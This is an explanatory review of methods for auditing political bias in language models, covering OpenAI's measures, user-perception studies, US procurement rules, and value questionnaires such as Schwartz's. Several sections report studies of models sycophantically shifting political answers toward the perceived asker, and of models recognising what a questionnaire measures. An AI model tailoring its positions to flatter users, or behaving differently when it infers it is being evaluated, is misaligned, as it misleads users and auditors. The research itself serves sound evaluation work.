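- amplifying the user's political slant (user escalation)
- presenting political opinions as the model's own (personal political expression)
- favouring one perspective when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for only one (asymmetric coverage)
- declining a political question without a good reason (political refusals)

None of the five measures has a left or right end, so answers that promote socialism could get the same score as answers that promote nationalism equally hard. OpenAI instead looks for the direction of bias by varying the questions. It wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The charged liberal versions led to more bias than the charged conservative ones.

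Scores run from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Zero is an ideal, and even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above it. The asymmetric coverage measure depends on which perspectives the judge considers legitimate, so it can't be used to determine whether an argument for military conquest deserves space.

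OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT replies have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor guide to how often the political ones are biased. If one reply in a thousand were political, nearly 10 percent of the political replies could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

### What users see as fair

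The Stanford and Dartmouth study, which supplied the Washington Post's questions, lets users decide what counts as neutral. Researchers showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 assessments of their slant. Even many Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, and one widely used model seemed to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics.

Andrew Hall, one of the authors, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies could measure users' perceptions and adjust their models to build broader trust. He said policymakers could also use the method to begin evaluating bias. The method is well suited to building trust, since people's trust in a chatbot depends on how its answers look to them. It also doesn't rely on AI judges, which the study found were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased.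 High agreement between Claude and GPT-5 on Anthropic's test therefore doesn't show that users would agree with either of them.

When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant and said they were more interested in using the models, apparently because the answers contained more ambivalent words. The same effect would favor a model that hedges about a well-established fact, and an accurate answer could look slanted if it annoys one party's voters. The respondents were all American, so their idea of a fair answer may not hold elsewhere.

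### What US government buyers require

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) requires models to be truthful on factual questions and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate replies in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

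The order assumes that an answer without ideology exists and treats ideology as something a developer adds to it. It doesn't refer to voters, parties or a midpoint. All its examples of added ideology are progressive. Its definition of DEI, for instance, includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Yet the order lets companies meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results. On that wording, a model with an openly declared conservative or progressive slant could comply.

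In December 2025, the White House budget office published guidance by its director, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and sets no score that a model must reach. Agencies must obtain documents such as the model's usage policy and technical summary, and must give users a way to report violations. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". The closest the rules come to a measurable neutral point is therefore equal treatment of opposing requests.

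Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for its own contracts in May. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, changed its approach more than once. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that a March draft required contractors only to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance, while the June draft required them to ensure it.

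The final clause, mandatory since 19 October, is looser. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that it drops the list of principles and asks for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But it reserves the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people could understand that phrase in very different ways. The Pentagon followed on 20 October with contract templates and a memo calling compliance mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). None of these documents defines the neutral point, so a contractor could pass one agency's test and fail another's with the same model.

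### Can any neutral point be defended?

A neutral point is easiest to defend when it is a rule that opponents could accept before seeing the results. Two people who disagree about abortion can both want a chatbot that would help either of them equally well, even if they disagree about where the centre is. A court can similarly give both parties equal time without deciding that their cases are equally strong. If the chatbot writes a careful essay for one person and a few bullet points for the other, both can see that it broke the rule.

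Agreement between different standards can also support a claim of bias. In the United States, comparisons with voters place most models on the left, and users from both parties also perceive them that way. These methods have different weaknesses, so one badly chosen neutral point could not explain both results.

A rule of equal treatment only works after someone has decided which views are entitled to it. Anthropic wants Claude to give the best case for "most viewpoints" when asked, which excludes some. People who hold the excluded views will not regard the boundary as neutral, and moving it only changes who is left out. Including every view isn't neutral either. In the 1850s, an American auditor who demanded equally good essays for and against slavery would have treated the question as open, which abolitionists denied. *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* concludes that no AI can be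 politically neutral, and Bruinsma and colleagues observe that the meanings of neutrality can be incompatible. For example, a one-sided essay written at a user's request can meet the equal-treatment standard, but it breaks a rule that every reply must cover both sides.

This argument succeeds against any claim that a model is neutral toward everyone, but it is much weaker against claims about particular requests. People can check whether Llama 4 gave worse help to one side of Anthropic's paired requests without agreeing on slavery, abortion or where the centre lies, provided they accept that the requests in each pair are comparable.

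## How the perceived questioner changes the answers

An auditor who compares a model's score with a neutral point usually assumes that the model would give the same answers to anyone. Survey researchers have long known that people often adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking, a pattern called an interviewer effect. Anderson, Silver and Abramson (1988), for example, studied how an interviewer's race affected the racial attitudes that black Americans expressed in national election surveys. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), an assessment of AI interviewers, cites research suggesting that people may be more forthcoming about sensitive topics with an automated questionnaire than with a human interviewer.

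Language models also adapt their answers to the person asking, which AI researchers call sycophancy. This probably comes in part from the later stages of training, when people rank several answers to the same request and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the highest-ranked ones. Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, so the model learns to agree.

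In a typical audit, the auditor doesn't express an opinion, so the model has nothing obvious to agree with. But a long list of multiple-choice questions about abortion and taxes still looks like the work of a researcher. If a model associates researchers with liberal views and shifts its answers to match, its audit score will partly reflect the views it associates with the auditor.

### The same questions from different askers

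Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel tested this hypothesis in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. In April 2026 they gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questionnaires were the Political Compass, a 25-question political quiz from the Pew Research Center, and 1,540 questions that Pew had asked Americans between 2017 and 2021. When they had no information about who was asking, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires.

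They then repeated the two shorter questionnaires and the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans, changing only a sentence at the start. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In other versions, the asker was a progressive Democrat, a university researcher auditing AI, or a researcher at a progressive or conservative think tank. The whole experiment produced 30,990 answers.

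For the survey questions, Törnberg and Schimmel checked whether each model's answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. For each party, they averaged the number of steps between the model's option and the options the party's supporters chose, then divided by the largest possible number of steps. The ranges in the table cover the six models.

| Who is asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
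|---|---|
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| No information | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of "no information" |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

On the Political Compass, the conservative asker moved GPT-5 from −1.07 to +0.47 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). Only GPT-4o stayed left of centre. Random variation can't explain these shifts, because most answers stayed the same when Törnberg and Schimmel ran the main comparison on the survey questions three more times.

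This is strong evidence that a score from one prompt doesn't show how a model will answer a user who has declared a party. Törnberg and Schimmel go further and argue, on weaker evidence, that the left lean in ordinary audits is itself partly an adjustment to the auditor, because the models predict that the auditor wants a left-leaning answer.

### Do models expect a liberal auditor?

In a follow-up, before answering each of the 30 most partisan questions, the models had to name the option that the asker wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, they named the Democratic option 75 percent of the time and the Republican one 11 percent. The Democratic figure rose to 87 percent for a progressive asker and fell to 19 percent for a conservative one. In another test, the models described the person most likely to be asking. Of 353 descriptions, 94 percent mentioned a researcher, a pollster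 or someone similar, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

These results fit the hypothesis, but a model may predict that the asker wants the answer the model would give anyway. If it has learned that climate change is a serious threat, it may predict that a researcher of any party wants to hear this because it is accurate. The models also rated the default asker's ideology at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), very close to the midpoint of 4.

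The academic cue is ambiguous too, because it should change the answers little if the models already assumed an academic was asking, or if they ignore askers who don't mention their politics.

A better test of whether models lean left mainly because they tailor their answers to an academic is to change who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel used the same 30 questions but presented the asker as an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework or a retiree. Most of the lean remained. On the distance scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the retiree and the ordinary American moved the models only about 0.03 further from the Democrats, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. The student made almost no difference. To explain the small shift, Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the default prompt may be slightly left of a nonpartisan one, or that models associate retirees and "ordinary Americans"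 with mildly conservative views.

### What the asymmetry can show

Identifying the asker as conservative had 8.0 times the effect of identifying them as progressive, on the distance measure. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the default prompt already implies someone who wants a left-leaning answer, so identifying the asker as progressive does little to change the answers.

A ceiling effect could produce the same pattern. A model that already sides with Democrats on about three-quarters of the questions can't move much further left. At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the progressive asker raised that share by about 15 of a possible 26 points, and the conservative asker lowered it by 45 of a possible 73. Both shifts cover roughly 60 percent of the available room, so the asymmetry in the table may reflect only where the models started.

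The factor of 8.0 is also unstable, because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. A second analysis by Törnberg and Schimmel gives about 13. The progressive asker's effect on the models' distance from Democrats was 0.000 when averaged over four runs. This distance can stay the same even when a model moves left. Suppose half of Democrats choose the most liberal of four options, 40 percent the next and 10 percent the third. A model that switches from the second option to the first has moved left, but its distance from Democrats is 0.2 with either answer.

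Törnberg and Schimmel also compare the models with one another. Those that leaned further left by default moved further right for the conservative asker (r = +0.80). If the lean were a firm ideology, they argue, the most left-leaning models should have resisted the conservative cue most. But the default position enters both sides of this correlation. If B is a model's default lean to the left and C is its lean with the conservative asker, the shift is B − C. B correlates with B − C even when B and C have nothing to do with each other. If they are unrelated and vary equally across models,

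r = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

The ranges in the table suggest that C varies more than B, which would reduce the correlation produced by the overlap, so the overlap may not account for the whole 0.80. But six models are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be zero.

The small sample also limits the significance test. The conservative asker had the larger effect on all six models, for which Törnberg and Schimmel report p = .031. Their test compares this result with all 2⁶ = 64 combinations of positive and negative signs for the six models. Only two combinations are as extreme as the real one, all positive or all negative, so p = 2/64 = .031, the lowest value this test can produce with six models. The result makes it unlikely that one or two unusual models caused the asymmetry, but it doesn't show how large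 the asymmetry is or what explains it.

Another possible explanation is that a model reads "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative Republican's view. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly contributes. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because answers also moved to the right, though by less, when the prompt presented the questioner as a researcher from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and that prompt didn't contain the ambiguous phrase.

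Törnberg and Schimmel call the default lean real under the prompts that auditors normally use, but concede that they haven't shown it would disappear under a neutral one. They also doubt that anyone can easily define a neutral prompt, since any wording may contain hints about who wrote it.

### Users who reveal their politics in conversation

Timoneda avoided the ambiguous instruction by scripting 7,500 conversations in which simulated users gradually reveal their opinions. After seven messages, the user asks a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then presses twice for a direct answer, but never requests a liberal or conservative one.

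GPT-5.5 still adapted its answers to the user. On a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), it averaged 6.79 when it had no information about the user, 8.40 for strong liberals and 4.82 for strong conservatives. Its average moved 1.6 points toward the liberals and 2.0 toward the conservatives, so the two shifts differed by far less than a factor of eight. This is one model on one topic, but it supports the ceiling explanation, because GPT-5.5's default position left room to move in either direction.

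Adaptation also depends on the topic. All six systems that Timoneda tested adjusted their views on pineapple pizza to suit the user. On climate change, four of them gave strong sceptics and firm believers answers within 0.2 points of each other on a ten-point scale, where 10 is the scientific consensus. Grok 4.3 was the clearest exception, averaging 9.64 when given no information about the user but 6.78 for strong sceptics.

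A user's declared politics affects models' answers much more than characteristics that only hint at it. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave eight models short user biographies followed by questions from national election surveys. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B on a five-point scale. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect.

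### What ChatGPT users see in their own accounts

Few people tell a chatbot that they are conservative Republicans, but it may have access to what they said in earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a field audit by researchers at Princeton University. Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, 160 Americans in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not told the memory setting, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

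Asking twice in each setting showed how much ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same. Answers with and without memory differed from each other by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party (p < 0.05). These figures are preliminary.

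The slant was subtle. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on. The researchers think most of the difference came from what the answers emphasised. They also found that answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often (quoted in Tameez, 2026, Nieman Lab).

The shifts in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment were far larger. A yes-or-no measure that averages about 73 percent has a standard deviation of about 44 percentage points, so the drop of 28 to 62 points for a conservative asker is roughly 0.6 to 1.4 standard deviations. This comparison is crude because the two studies measured different things, but the units alone are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

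One likely reason is that memory often contains few clues about a user's party. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found personal data, as defined by European privacy law, in only 28 percent of the entries. It is hard to infer how someone votes from notes about their recipes or spreadsheets. If memory revealed the party of only one user in five, and ChatGPT adapted only to those users, an average shift of 0.10 standard deviations across all users would mean an average shift of 0.5 among those whose party was revealed.

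The two studies also asked different questions. Törnberg and Schimmel chose the most divisive survey questions and made the models pick an option. The Princeton participants asked questions like "How have the tariffs affected the country?", which ChatGPT can answer at length with points for both sides. The Princeton audit also tested a finished product with its own system prompt, while Törnberg and Schimmel tested older models without one.

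Finally, the Algorithms+Elections Project notes that even with memory off, models can often still access a user's full name and approximate location. If ChatGPT adapts to those as well, the comparison understates the total effect of knowing who is asking. The audit can't separate these explanations. It better shows what ChatGPT users see, while Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment better shows how far an answer can move when the user declares a party.

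### Reporting a profile across askers

Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that auditors systematically vary the asker's identity and report how the answers change. This would produce a response profile, with a score for each kind of asker, instead of a single point on the scale. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues similarly want audits to report both a model's default position and how easily that position shifts.

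Timoneda's results on abortion roughly show what a profile adds. The table counts a reply as taking no position if the system refused to give its own view, even if it described both sides.

| System | Replies that took no position | Average position, lowest to highest user group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
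| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers outside one group |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | None |

If an auditor scored every refusal as 5, the middle of the scale, all the systems except GPT-5.5 would look roughly balanced, but the averages would hide differences in how they treated different users. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its replies to strong conservatives and only 3 percent of its replies to everyone else, while Gemma refused everyone. The averages would also hide changes between versions. With refusals scored as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72, but Grok 3 adapted to users on both sides and Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives.

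Timoneda therefore proposes reporting four things for each topic: what share of users get an answer, how that share varies with their politics, how the position the model takes varies with their politics, and what a refusal conveys. DeepSeek and Mistral, for example, declined most direct questions about abortion but had already sided with users earlier in the conversation.

A profile still depends on which user traits the auditor varies. American party labels would mean little in a Swedish audit. *Poli-Bias* varies the user's nationality instead of party because its questions concern international conflicts. Averaging the profile into one score would require an assumption about what share of the model's users belongs to each group.

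The auditor also has to decide how askers reveal their politics. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues gave 13 models either a description of the user's political group or an opinion with no group attached. The description alone moved every model toward the views it associates with that group. But the models that reacted most to the description tended to react least to a stated opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76). Kimi K2.5 was among the models that shifted most with the description, yet it moved away from users' stated opinions. An audit that varied only the opinions would have missed how much it shifts when told the user's political group.

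## Value frameworks with several dimensions

A profile across askers still places every answer somewhere between left and right. Other auditors score a model on several dimensions, so that opposite leanings on different subjects don't cancel out. They usually take the dimensions from political science or psychology, where researchers developed them to describe people. The auditor still has to decide which answers count toward each dimension and show that a framework built for people fits a language model.

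### Separate economic and cultural axes

Faulborn and colleagues split the left-right line into an economic axis and a cultural one. They cite work by Carmines and colleagues (2012) suggesting that two left-right dimensions describe the American public's ideology better than one. The two authors who coded each statement as left or right also sorted it as economic or cultural, with a kappa of 0.76. In symbols, the score from the first section, which they calculated separately for each axis, is

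B_d = (A_d − D_d) / (A_d + D_d + N_d)

score = (B_right − B_left) / 2

where d is either the left-wing or the right-wing statements, and A, D and N are the numbers of replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

Suppose a model agrees with 60 percent of the left-wing economic statements, disagrees with 20 percent and is neutral on the rest, and does the reverse for the right-wing ones. B_left is then 0.4 and B_right is −0.4, which gives an economic score of −0.4. If its cultural answers lean right to the same degree, its cultural score is +0.4. With equal numbers of economic and cultural statements, a single axis would put this model at zero.

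Faulborn and colleagues used statements from the World Values Survey because the Political Compass has little documentation and includes irrelevant items, such as one about astrology. They found that models trained to follow instructions generally leaned left, but that the Political Compass exaggerated the lean of some, including GPT-3.5.

The survey's good reputation applies to its questions but not to the left-right key, which the two authors made themselves. One statement is that it is good to have a strong leader "who does not have to bother with parliament and elections", and its rewritten opposite calls for a democratic leader accountable to the people. The method requires labeling one of these left-wing and the other right-wing, so support for elections counts toward one side of politics. The Washington Post's question about authoritarian government had the same problem.

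### Axes that share a name

When one scale is split into several, different tests may also define "authority" or "culture" differently. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models three online quizzes: the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8Values. SapplyValues has three axes and 8Values has four. Both separate attitudes to authority from cultural progressivism, which the Political Compass combines in its social axis. The researchers aligned the direction of the axes and checked how closely the models' scores on them agreed.

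| Axes compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Economic: Political Compass and 8Values | 0.92 |
| Economic: Political Compass and SapplyValues | 0.91 |
| Political Compass social and SapplyValues progressivism | 0.72 |
| Political Compass social and SapplyValues authority | 0.03 |
| Political Compass social and 8Values authority | 0.74 |
| SapplyValues authority and 8Values authority | −0.19 |

Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the Political Compass's social axis reflects cultural values rather than attitudes to authority. If so, a model that an auditor calls "authoritarian" because of a high score may only be socially conservative. But the last two rows complicate this conclusion, because the social axis does track authority as 8Values measures it, and the two authority axes don't agree with each other. At least one of them must be measuring something other than authority in these models,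 and the correlations can't show which. It is therefore unclear what an "authority" score means, though economic scores hold up well when the auditor changes the quiz.

The same problem affects their comparison of two Llama 3 models before and after instruction tuning. The larger one moved from −3.12 to +2.81 on SapplyValues' progressive axis but stayed at about 58 on the societal axis of 8Values. On the Political Compass, the two untuned models scored −4.62 and −4.31 on the social axis and close to zero on the economic one. A respondent who strongly disagreed with every statement would probably land in almost the same place, so these scores may not reflect political positions at all.

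Sakhawat and colleagues also tested whether a model's ideological position predicts its performance on a political task. The models rated 1,063 news articles on a seven-point scale from far left to far right, and the researchers compared the ratings with labels from media-monitoring organisations. As a group, the models recognised far-left articles more accurately than far-right ones, but none of the ideological scores in the regressions significantly predicted a model's errors. In the result closest to significance (p = 0.066), more progressive models had a smaller accuracy gap between far-left and far-right articles, the opposite of what one would expect.

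The evidence that a model's political position and its performance are unrelated is weak. Nearly all the models fell in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass, so their scores varied little, and 26 models are too few to detect a modest effect. Still, the result means an auditor can't assume a left-leaning model will misjudge right-wing news.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Political axes describe positions on policy. Psychologists have also tried to measure the broader goals behind such positions, and the framework that Ye and colleagues found most often in research on language models is Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, from 1992. It has ten values in four groups:

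| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | Self-enhancement |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so someone who cares about tradition will probably care about conformity too. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, it is hard to pursue novelty and obey custom at the same time.

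*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) describes how researchers measure Schwartz's values and test whether they form a circle. The Portrait Values Questionnaire has 40 short descriptions of fictional people, and respondents rate how much each person resembles them on a six-point scale. Averaging the ratings for each value gives ten scores. The researcher then calculates how strongly each pair of values correlates across respondents and feeds the correlations into multidimensional scaling, which draws a map that places values that go together near each other. With human data, the values typically form a circle in roughly the order Schwartz predicted.

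*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) emphasises that the circle depends on opposed values correlating negatively. Researchers often subtract each respondent's average rating before calculating correlations, because some people rate everything highly, but the subtraction itself creates some negative correlations. If ten scores with equal variances must add up to zero, the average correlation between them is −1/9, whatever the respondents believe. Negative correlations therefore support the theory only if they occur between the values it treats as opposed.

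The human evidence is fairly strong. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) summarises research on a later version with 19 values. That research supported the circle across many cultures and linked people's values to their behaviour. But all of this evidence comes from differences among people, so it can't show that the same circle describes one model's answers.

Schwartz's values are related to political positions. When Yehudai and colleagues told models to act like people who prize conservation or self-enhancement, the models agreed with more conservative political statements, as such people tend to do. Two models could therefore get the same right-leaning score for different reasons, one because its answers favor tradition and the other because its answers favor ambition.

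### Five moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Its questionnaire contains statements such as "It can never be right to kill a human being", and the score for each foundation is the average answer to its items. The theory's political use is based mainly on a difference between liberals and conservatives that Graham, Haidt and Nosek reported in 2009. Hagendorff's argument about harm relies on the same difference.

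The questionnaire can give different results from a political test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Pellert and colleagues in which older language models such as BERT stressed moral norms usually associated with conservative views. BERT is much simpler than a chatbot and wasn't trained in how to behave toward users, so this doesn't contradict the left lean that most audits find. But it would be hard to express the result as one left-right score without deciding how much weight to give purity relative to fairness.

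### Ten traits added up to one score

Khetan and Khetan do make that kind of decision. PoliticsBench puts models through 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over a union at work, with four stages of rising pressure to take a side. AI judges rate how strongly each reply shows each of the ten traits, from 0 to 20. The benchmark then combines the ratings into its overall score, on which positive numbers are left-wing:

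overall = Σ wᵢ(sᵢ − 10)

where sᵢ is the rating for trait i and wᵢ is its weight, positive for the five liberal traits and negative for the five conservative ones. The table gives half of the traits for three models. The overall scores come from the paper's breakdown by trait, which places Grok further right than the −8 mentioned earlier.

| Trait | Weight | Claude | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
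| Deference to authority | −1.125 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Egalitarianism | +1.125 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 7.5 |
| Individual responsibility | −0.875 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 17.4 |
| Moral certainty | −1.000 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 17.9 |
| Nuanced pragmatism | +0.875 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 10.2 |
| **Overall, all ten traits** | | **+27.6** | **+24.5** | **−17.8** |

The separate traits are more informative than the total score. Grok has the most right-wing score of the eight models but defers to authority less than Claude or GPT. Its score comes mostly from its emphasis on individual responsibility, its low egalitarianism and its moral certainty, a profile that fits a libertarian better than a traditionalist. The models' positions in the scenarios are also more mixed than their total scores. Claude scored well to the left but opposed a $25 minimum wage, and none of the eight models supported teaching gender theory in elementary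 schools.

PoliticsBench's weights count nuanced pragmatism as left-wing and moral certainty as right-wing, although a committed socialist can be as certain as a committed conservative. Under the formula, this pair contributes −7.7 of Grok's −17.8 points and +6.7 of Claude's +27.6.

An answer with full marks for pragmatism, none for certainty and a neutral 10 on everything else would score +18.75. These two dimensions alone could therefore account for the +15.5 the judges gave the balanced sample answer.

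### Who decides which value an answer expresses

A framework also limits what an auditor can find, because an answer that fits none of its values is left out of the results. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, show how often this can happen. They took summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, translated them into 14 languages and collected 588 morals from human readers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote another 392 morals for the same stories. Each model then labeled all the morals with any of Schwartz's ten values that applied.

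| Who wrote the morals | No value found by GPT-4o | No value found by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35.9% | 4.8% |
| AI models | 2.6% | 0.1% |

Whichever coder classified them, the models' morals fit Schwartz's list of ten values more easily than people's did. Two readers of a Korean story wrote that fate "takes strange paths" and "always finds you", recognisable lessons that don't obviously belong to any of the ten values. GPT-4o's morals for the same story were about selfless love and sacrifice, which fit benevolence well. An auditor who looked only at model-written text could conclude that the list covers nearly everything.

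The size of the gap depends heavily on the coder. Schwartz's list misses more than a third of the morals readers took from the stories according to GPT-4o's labels, but only about one in 20 according to Gemini's. The two coders agreed on 85.3 percent of individual labels, though many of those were probably an easy "no", which would inflate the agreement. They ranked the values similarly by frequency (a correlation of 0.87), so comparisons between values are more reliable than any of the percentages. Wu and Piper treat the labels as a way to compare groups, not as the truth about each moral.

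Data cleaning may also have widened the gap. About 12 percent of the human morals were replaced because they looked too much like AI output. Even if every discarded moral had expressed a Schwartz value and every replacement had lacked one, GPT-4o's figure for people would still have been about 24 percent without the replacements, but Gemini's much smaller gap could have disappeared.

The mapping from answers to values can affect results as much as the choice of coder. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored 106 models on Schwartz's values using 242 questions from the World Values Survey instead of Schwartz's questionnaire. Five AI models helped decide whether each question counted for a value (+1), against it (−1) or not at all (0). This is the scoring formula from the first section with ten keys instead of one.

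On this measure, stimulation ranks first and hedonism second among GPT-4.1's values. On Schwartz's own questionnaire, models tend to favour benevolence and universalism, and in Wu and Piper's study hedonism was rarer in morals written by models than in those written by humans. These studies used different models, which might explain the difference, but the mapping is also a poor guide to models because it gets people's values wrong. It ranks power second for the survey's human respondents, while Wu and Piper note that cross-cultural research usually finds power at the bottom and benevolence at the top.

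### Human questionnaires on language models

Auditors who use an established questionnaire don't have to devise their own mapping, but such questionnaires have been validated only on people. Jung and colleagues gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and two tests of sexism and racism. Rewording the statements changed the models' answers about as much as it changed those of 150 Americans, with a few exceptions among the smaller models. Reversing the order of the answer options, which barely affects people, changed the models' answers much more than rewording did. On the sexism test, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers after the reversal.

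The scores correlated with one another as theory predicts, which is one traditional check of validity. Models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores, as in people, and models that valued fairness more were less hostile to women on the questionnaire. But the scores were a poor guide to how models behaved in practical tasks. Models that scored as less sexist tended to use more stereotyped language in reference letters, and those that scored as less racist tended to steer black and white users toward more unequal neighbourhoods. When Jung and colleagues asked models for advice on realistic moral dilemmas, the advice correlated weakly or negatively with the morality questionnaire.

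The questionnaires may not measure the same dimensions in models as in people. Jung and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of personality tests (Peereboom et al.; Sühr et al.) in which factor analysis of models' answers produced arbitrary factors that didn't match those found in people. They also cite work showing that negating an item can affect models' answers, as a habit of agreeing would. Jung and colleagues did not run a factor analysis because it needs a sample of individuals, and nobody knows what a proper sample of language models would be.

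*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with their replies to ordinary requests. It used Value Portrait, a set of 104 real questions with five possible replies to each. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how much the replies resembled their own thinking and had also answered a value questionnaire. A reply was labelled with a value, such as benevolence, if people who scored high on that value tended to identify with the reply. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each of eight open models was to generate each reply, and used these likelihoods to rank the ten values.

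The long and short versions of Schwartz's questionnaire gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the long version and the replies correlated at only 0.31. The value an item was meant to measure explained 53 percent of the variation in models' answers to the questionnaire, compared with 23 percent expected by chance. For the replies, the labels explained no more of the variation than expected by chance.

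One likely reason is that models can recognize what a questionnaire measures. When Song and colleagues asked them to identify the value or trait behind each item, the models scored 0.69 to 0.83 on the questionnaires, where 1 is perfect, and 0.09 on the replies. The researchers then rewrote the items to be less obvious. The share of variation explained by the intended trait fell from 49 to 24 percent on a personality test. On the values questionnaire it fell from 53 to 43 percent, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), so the explanation is better supported for personality than for values.

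Role-play also affected the two measures differently. When models were told to answer as, for example, an old, young, left-wing or right-wing person, their questionnaire answers shifted in roughly the direction that European survey data would predict, but their reply probabilities on average did not. An auditor who relied on the questionnaire would overestimate how well a model can stand in for a conservative voter.

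The replies may be poor measures of values. When Song and colleagues checked this on human participants, questionnaire scores predicted which replies people identified with, but only weakly. The value labels explained about 8 percent of the variation in people's ratings, against 2 percent by chance. Some of the gap between 0.74 and 0.31 may therefore come from the weakness of the replies as a test. The probabilities a model gives these replies also aren't the same as what it would write freely. The result still counts against using a questionnaire score alone to describe how a model treats its users.

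### Finding the circle in models' text

Some researchers have nevertheless found Schwartz's circle in what models write. *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023) counted value-related words in ChatGPT's responses to the names or definitions of the ten values. The resulting two-dimensional map resembled the theoretical circle, with an overall similarity of about 0.93 on an index where 1 is a perfect match. The agreement was mostly on the first dimension (0.83 to 0.92). The second matched poorly (0.43 to 0.53), and universalism ended up near security and conformity, far from its place in the theory.

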